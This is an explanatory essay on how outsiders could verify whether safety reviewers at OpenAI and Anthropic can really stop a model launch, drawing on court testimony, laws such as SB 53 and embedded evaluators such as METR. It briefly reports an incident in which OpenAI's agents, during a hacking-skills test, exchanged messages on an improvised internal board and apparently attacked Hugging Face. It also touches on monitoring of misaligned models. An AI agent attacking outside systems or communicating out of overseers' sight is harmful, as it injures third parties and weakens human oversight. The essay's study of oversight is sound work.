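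This settles whether the committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain, whose report Calvin and four others signed, has no wish to flatter OpenAI, but it accepted the testimony and marked OpenAI as compliant on this commitment.

The testimony does not show whether the committee could impose a delay that OpenAI's executives opposed. If nobody pushed back, the executives agreed to every delay, perhaps because they knew the committee could insist, or because it asked only for delays they were ready to accept. Kolter said "request" both times, and people do not usually request what they can order, though he may only have been speaking politely.

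Kolter did not name the models or give the dates, reasons or lengths of the two delays. One could have been Altman's postponement of gpt-oss in July 2025, or the public may never have noticed either delay. If either request came before the November 2025 interview, Kolter could have given a reassuring answer there but didn't. Because companies can keep such requests confidential, outsiders can't conclude from silence that a veto has gone unused.

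Informal delays may matter more than formal ones. A committee that can ask for more data before its final review can hold up a model without accusing anyone of recklessness, and managers learn to have the data ready. The phrase "final review" also suggests that the committee looks at major models before they launch, but it is less clear that a launch has to wait for its approval. The agreements with the attorneys general refer to a contract that gives the committee an approval right over safety and security matters, but OpenAI has not published the contract or the board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Depending on the contract's wording, a launch might need the committee's approval, or it might go ahead unless the committee objects.

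It is also unclear how much information reaches the committee, since Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that its part-time members have their own staff. Kolter testified that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety, but they work for the company he oversees. Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, told the court that the business was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation.

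The attack on Hugging Face could show whether warnings reach the committee, but OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier signs of trouble. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised internal board since 12 May. On 27 June, OpenAI staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to a test of the models' hacking skills but advised that stopping the test "was not required". OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack.

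### How much silence proves

Most AI companies have never reported that their safety staff stopped a launch. The more often a working veto would stop a launch, the more strongly this lack of reports suggests that the staff don't have one.

If a working veto would stop 5% of launches, the chance that 20 launches in a row go ahead is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so a company with a working veto would often have no stopped launches to report. If the veto would stop 20% of launches, the chance is 0.8^20, or about 1%, and 20 launches without a stop would be strong evidence that the veto doesn't work.

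The same calculation shows how many launches an outsider would need to examine. If none of 20 launches was stopped, the outsider can rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only a veto that would stop more than about 14% of launches. To rule out one that would stop 5%, the outsider would need 59 launches with no stops, which would take almost five years even for a company that releases a model every month. Twenty minor updates to one model also provide much less evidence than 20 new models, since a reviewer who accepted the first version will probably accept the rest.

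An outsider might initially think that a company's veto is equally likely to be real or fake, and that a real one would stop 5% of launches. After 20 launches without a stop, the outsider should lower the chance that the veto is real from 50% to about 26%, which is a sizeable drop but still leaves plenty of room for doubt. (With a fake veto, 20 launches would always pass without a stop. With a real one, this would happen 36% of the time, and 0.36 ÷ 1.36 is about 0.26.)

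Early cancellations make the absence of publicly known vetoes even less informative. Suppose a company's staff propose 100 models and its safety team vetoes 20 of them, 15 before the public has heard of them and 5 shortly before launch. Outsiders know about 85 models, of which the team vetoed 5, or about 6%. At that rate, outsiders have about a 30% chance of seeing no vetoes among 20 models, even though the team vetoes one in five proposed models.

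A veto that everyone believes in may rarely be used, because engineers who know what the reviewers will refuse can fix the problem first or decide not to submit the model. If only 2% of the models that reach the reviewers are bad enough to refuse, there is about a 67% chance that none of 20 submitted models will be refused. Outsiders can therefore see almost the same public record whether the veto is excellent or worthless.

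For this reason, counting launches is a poor test of a veto. One well-documented case in which reviewers refused approval, the chief executive wanted to go ahead, and the company waited would be stronger evidence than any run of 20 launches. It would show that the veto held, at least under those leaders.

### What the law makes companies disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Breaking it carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they are following their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer would therefore take a legal risk by claiming that its reviewers had approved a model when they had refused, which makes developers'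 published claims somewhat more believable than they were in 2023.

SB 53 does not require anyone to have a veto. A framework that lets the chief executive decide everything would comply, and a vague framework is hard to violate. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, the company judges for itself which risks are acceptable, so it would break the rule only if it failed its own standard. OpenAI also documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. An investigator with both the recommendations and the justification could see whether the company had overruled its advisers.

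Not For Private Gain also points out that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework leaves out the specific duties that the company's older Preparedness Framework gives the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI submits the newer document as its framework under SB 53, so it is uncertain whether breaking a promise that appears only in the older one would break the law.

In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that Altman rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was confident in its compliance. The group could make its case only because OpenAI's safety framework was public. It could not demand to see the internal review, and only California's attorney general can sue.

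SB 53's whistleblower rules could bring out more information. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can go to the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers if they have good reason to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report inside the company and keep directors informed of the reports.

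A tester who saw a manager hide a recommendation could tell the state with some protection. That protection may not apply to a tester who was only overruled, because a company breaks no rule by ignoring reviewers whose role is advisory. It also covers reports to officials but not to newspapers, so the public might never hear about a justified complaint.

New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, requires companies to publish safety frameworks, as California does, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The version legislators first passed would have barred companies from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule would have given safety staff a legal argument against a launch, but legislators dropped it in negotiations with the governor. The remaining requirements may show outsiders that something went wrong at a company,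 but not that a reviewer had tried to prevent it.

European officials can probably see more than the public. Under the EU's code of practice, companies must divide up responsibility for managing the risks of each covered model and send the European Commission's AI Office a report explaining why they consider those risks acceptable. OpenAI describes its published framework as only a public summary of the one it keeps for European purposes. The fuller text may identify who can refuse a launch, and the AI Office can ask, but the code does not require the office to share the answer with anyone else.

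Investigations can produce the best documents. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under its agreements with the attorneys general, reports that California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face attack. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to provide documents about safety incidents and safeguards. These officials can compel a company to hand over memos it would never publish. But investigations usually start after something has gone wrong, and the files may stay sealed unless a case reaches court.

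Stock-market rules help outsiders a little. Anthropic filed its prospectus for investors with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A listed company can face lawsuits for misleading investors about anything important to the share price, which would include a long delay to its main product. But a company can truthfully warn that "we may delay models for safety reasons" whether or not its testers can stop a launch. Companies going public generally also have to file their most important contracts, which could reveal more. OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares in 2027 or sooner, and its filings might include the contract behind the SSC's approval right.

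### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test models with the same kind of access as customers. Since the summer of 2026, some have worked inside the companies, where they could in principle watch them decide whether to launch a model.

METR wrote its first review of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report before it had that kind of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out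 misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A team from METR moved into Anthropic's offices. From 12 August to 29 October, the team interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data, work equivalent to two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR now had "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) said the team had six members and that Anthropic could still require METR to remove some sensitive findings.

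The stay led to a second review in November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the risk that AI would speed up AI research. The evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of an Anthropic report with the private version that METR could read. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. Anthropic's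 policy had used much the same measure to define the models it might have to delay. Readers of the public version would have thought the company was more certain than it was about a number that affects its launches.

Only someone with access could have noticed this. But Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public has to take METR's word for much of its reasoning. METR had at least secured the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it, so readers can discount the conclusion if something important is missing.

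Neither review was about who can stop a launch. The evaluators could have looked into it, because Anthropic's Risk Report discusses how the company reviews a model before staff may use it, and Dario Amodei had asked embedded evaluators to check that companies keep their safety commitments. An embedded evaluator can ask the Responsible Scaling Officer whether the chief executive has ever gone ahead despite an objection, and ask to see the related emails.

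Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who, unlike METR, have the power of the state behind them.

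Gyges is right that METR cannot stop a launch, but to check a veto, evaluators only need to see the records and be free to report what they find. Anthropic could throw them out, though that would be news. A less obvious danger is that evaluators who want to be invited back soften their reports. Friendships between evaluators and company staff could easily affect a judgement about whether an officer would stand up to the chief executive, but they are unlikely to affect a count of how many launches went ahead against advice.

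OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They work on site and can talk to employees, under rules on conflicts of interest and disagreements with the company. Each works within an agreed scope, covering matters such as the models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay of some months could make a warning about a dangerous model useless, but would do little harm to a finding about who made the final decision on a launch.

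Having four groups makes it harder for OpenAI to rely on one friendly evaluator. But if each group examines a different technical system, all four could do excellent work without reading the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The simplest improvement would be to include launch decisions in what one group reviews.

### Grades from outside

Most people will never see inside the companies, so some rely on scorecards. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. On governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-.

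The index helps outsiders check whether a right exists. Its reviewers read the companies' frameworks and found that some lacked "clear decision authority". They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. At xAI, they found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision. They urged OpenAI to stop letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group, which would give the group a veto.

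The index is much less useful for checking whether anyone has used a right, because it relies on what companies publish or report about themselves. The index warns that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what companies do. A company with strong private controls could score badly because it discloses little about them. The evidence also stops on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and the pauses that followed. Sneha Revanur, one of the seven graders, founded Encode, where Calvin works. That connection does not make the grades wrong, but it makes agreement between the index and Not For Private Gain weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected critics would be.

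### Records that would verify a veto

A short set of records would answer most of these questions:

- The full text of the rule, contract or board resolution that creates the right, and the names of the people who can change it.
- For each model reviewed, the planned launch date, the date the tests ended, the reviewers' recommendation, the decision, the person who made it, and the actual launch date.
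- The recommendation in the reviewers' own words, next to the version that reached the decision-maker.
- A list of the models that skipped review, with the reason and the name of whoever exempted them.
- A list of the models that the company abandoned or held back partly for safety reasons, including those it never announced.
- The appointment and departure dates of everyone with a veto, so that outsiders can see who left soon after refusing a launch.

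Outsiders need the planned launch date to tell a delay from an ordinary schedule. The list of exempted models would show when a company had used an exemption, the most convenient way to avoid a review. The list of abandoned models would let outsiders count launches that were dropped without an announcement. Anthropic has made a start with its August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers some unreleased models. The report refers to one only as "Model 2", which shows that a company can discuss a model without revealing its name.

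A company could also test a veto with a drill. On the day of a minor update, someone with veto power would refuse to approve it without warning the product team, and an outside evaluator would check whether the release stopped. This would show whether the people who carry out releases know they need permission, though it would not reproduce the pressure of a major launch.

Companies object that such records contain secrets. Anthropic argues that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that other parts, such as details of its computing and training, are commercially sensitive. These are good reasons to withhold a test that explains how a model nearly built a weapon, but poor reasons to withhold the number of times reviewers asked for a delay. Kolter gave that number in open court, and this is not known to have harmed OpenAI's security.

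Launch dates are harder to publish, because rivals would like to know what a company planned to release and when. The company could publish them a year later, when the model would usually be out of date.

The best objection to publishing every memo is that reviewers who expect the public to read their recommendations may write more cautiously, or telephone instead. Lawyers might encourage this, since a written warning that executives ignored would help anyone suing the company after an accident. Publication could therefore make the memos less informative. An embedded evaluator avoids much of this problem by reading the originals in private and publishing only totals: how many launches the staff reviewed in a year, how many times they asked for a delay or a refusal, and how many times the company launched anyway.
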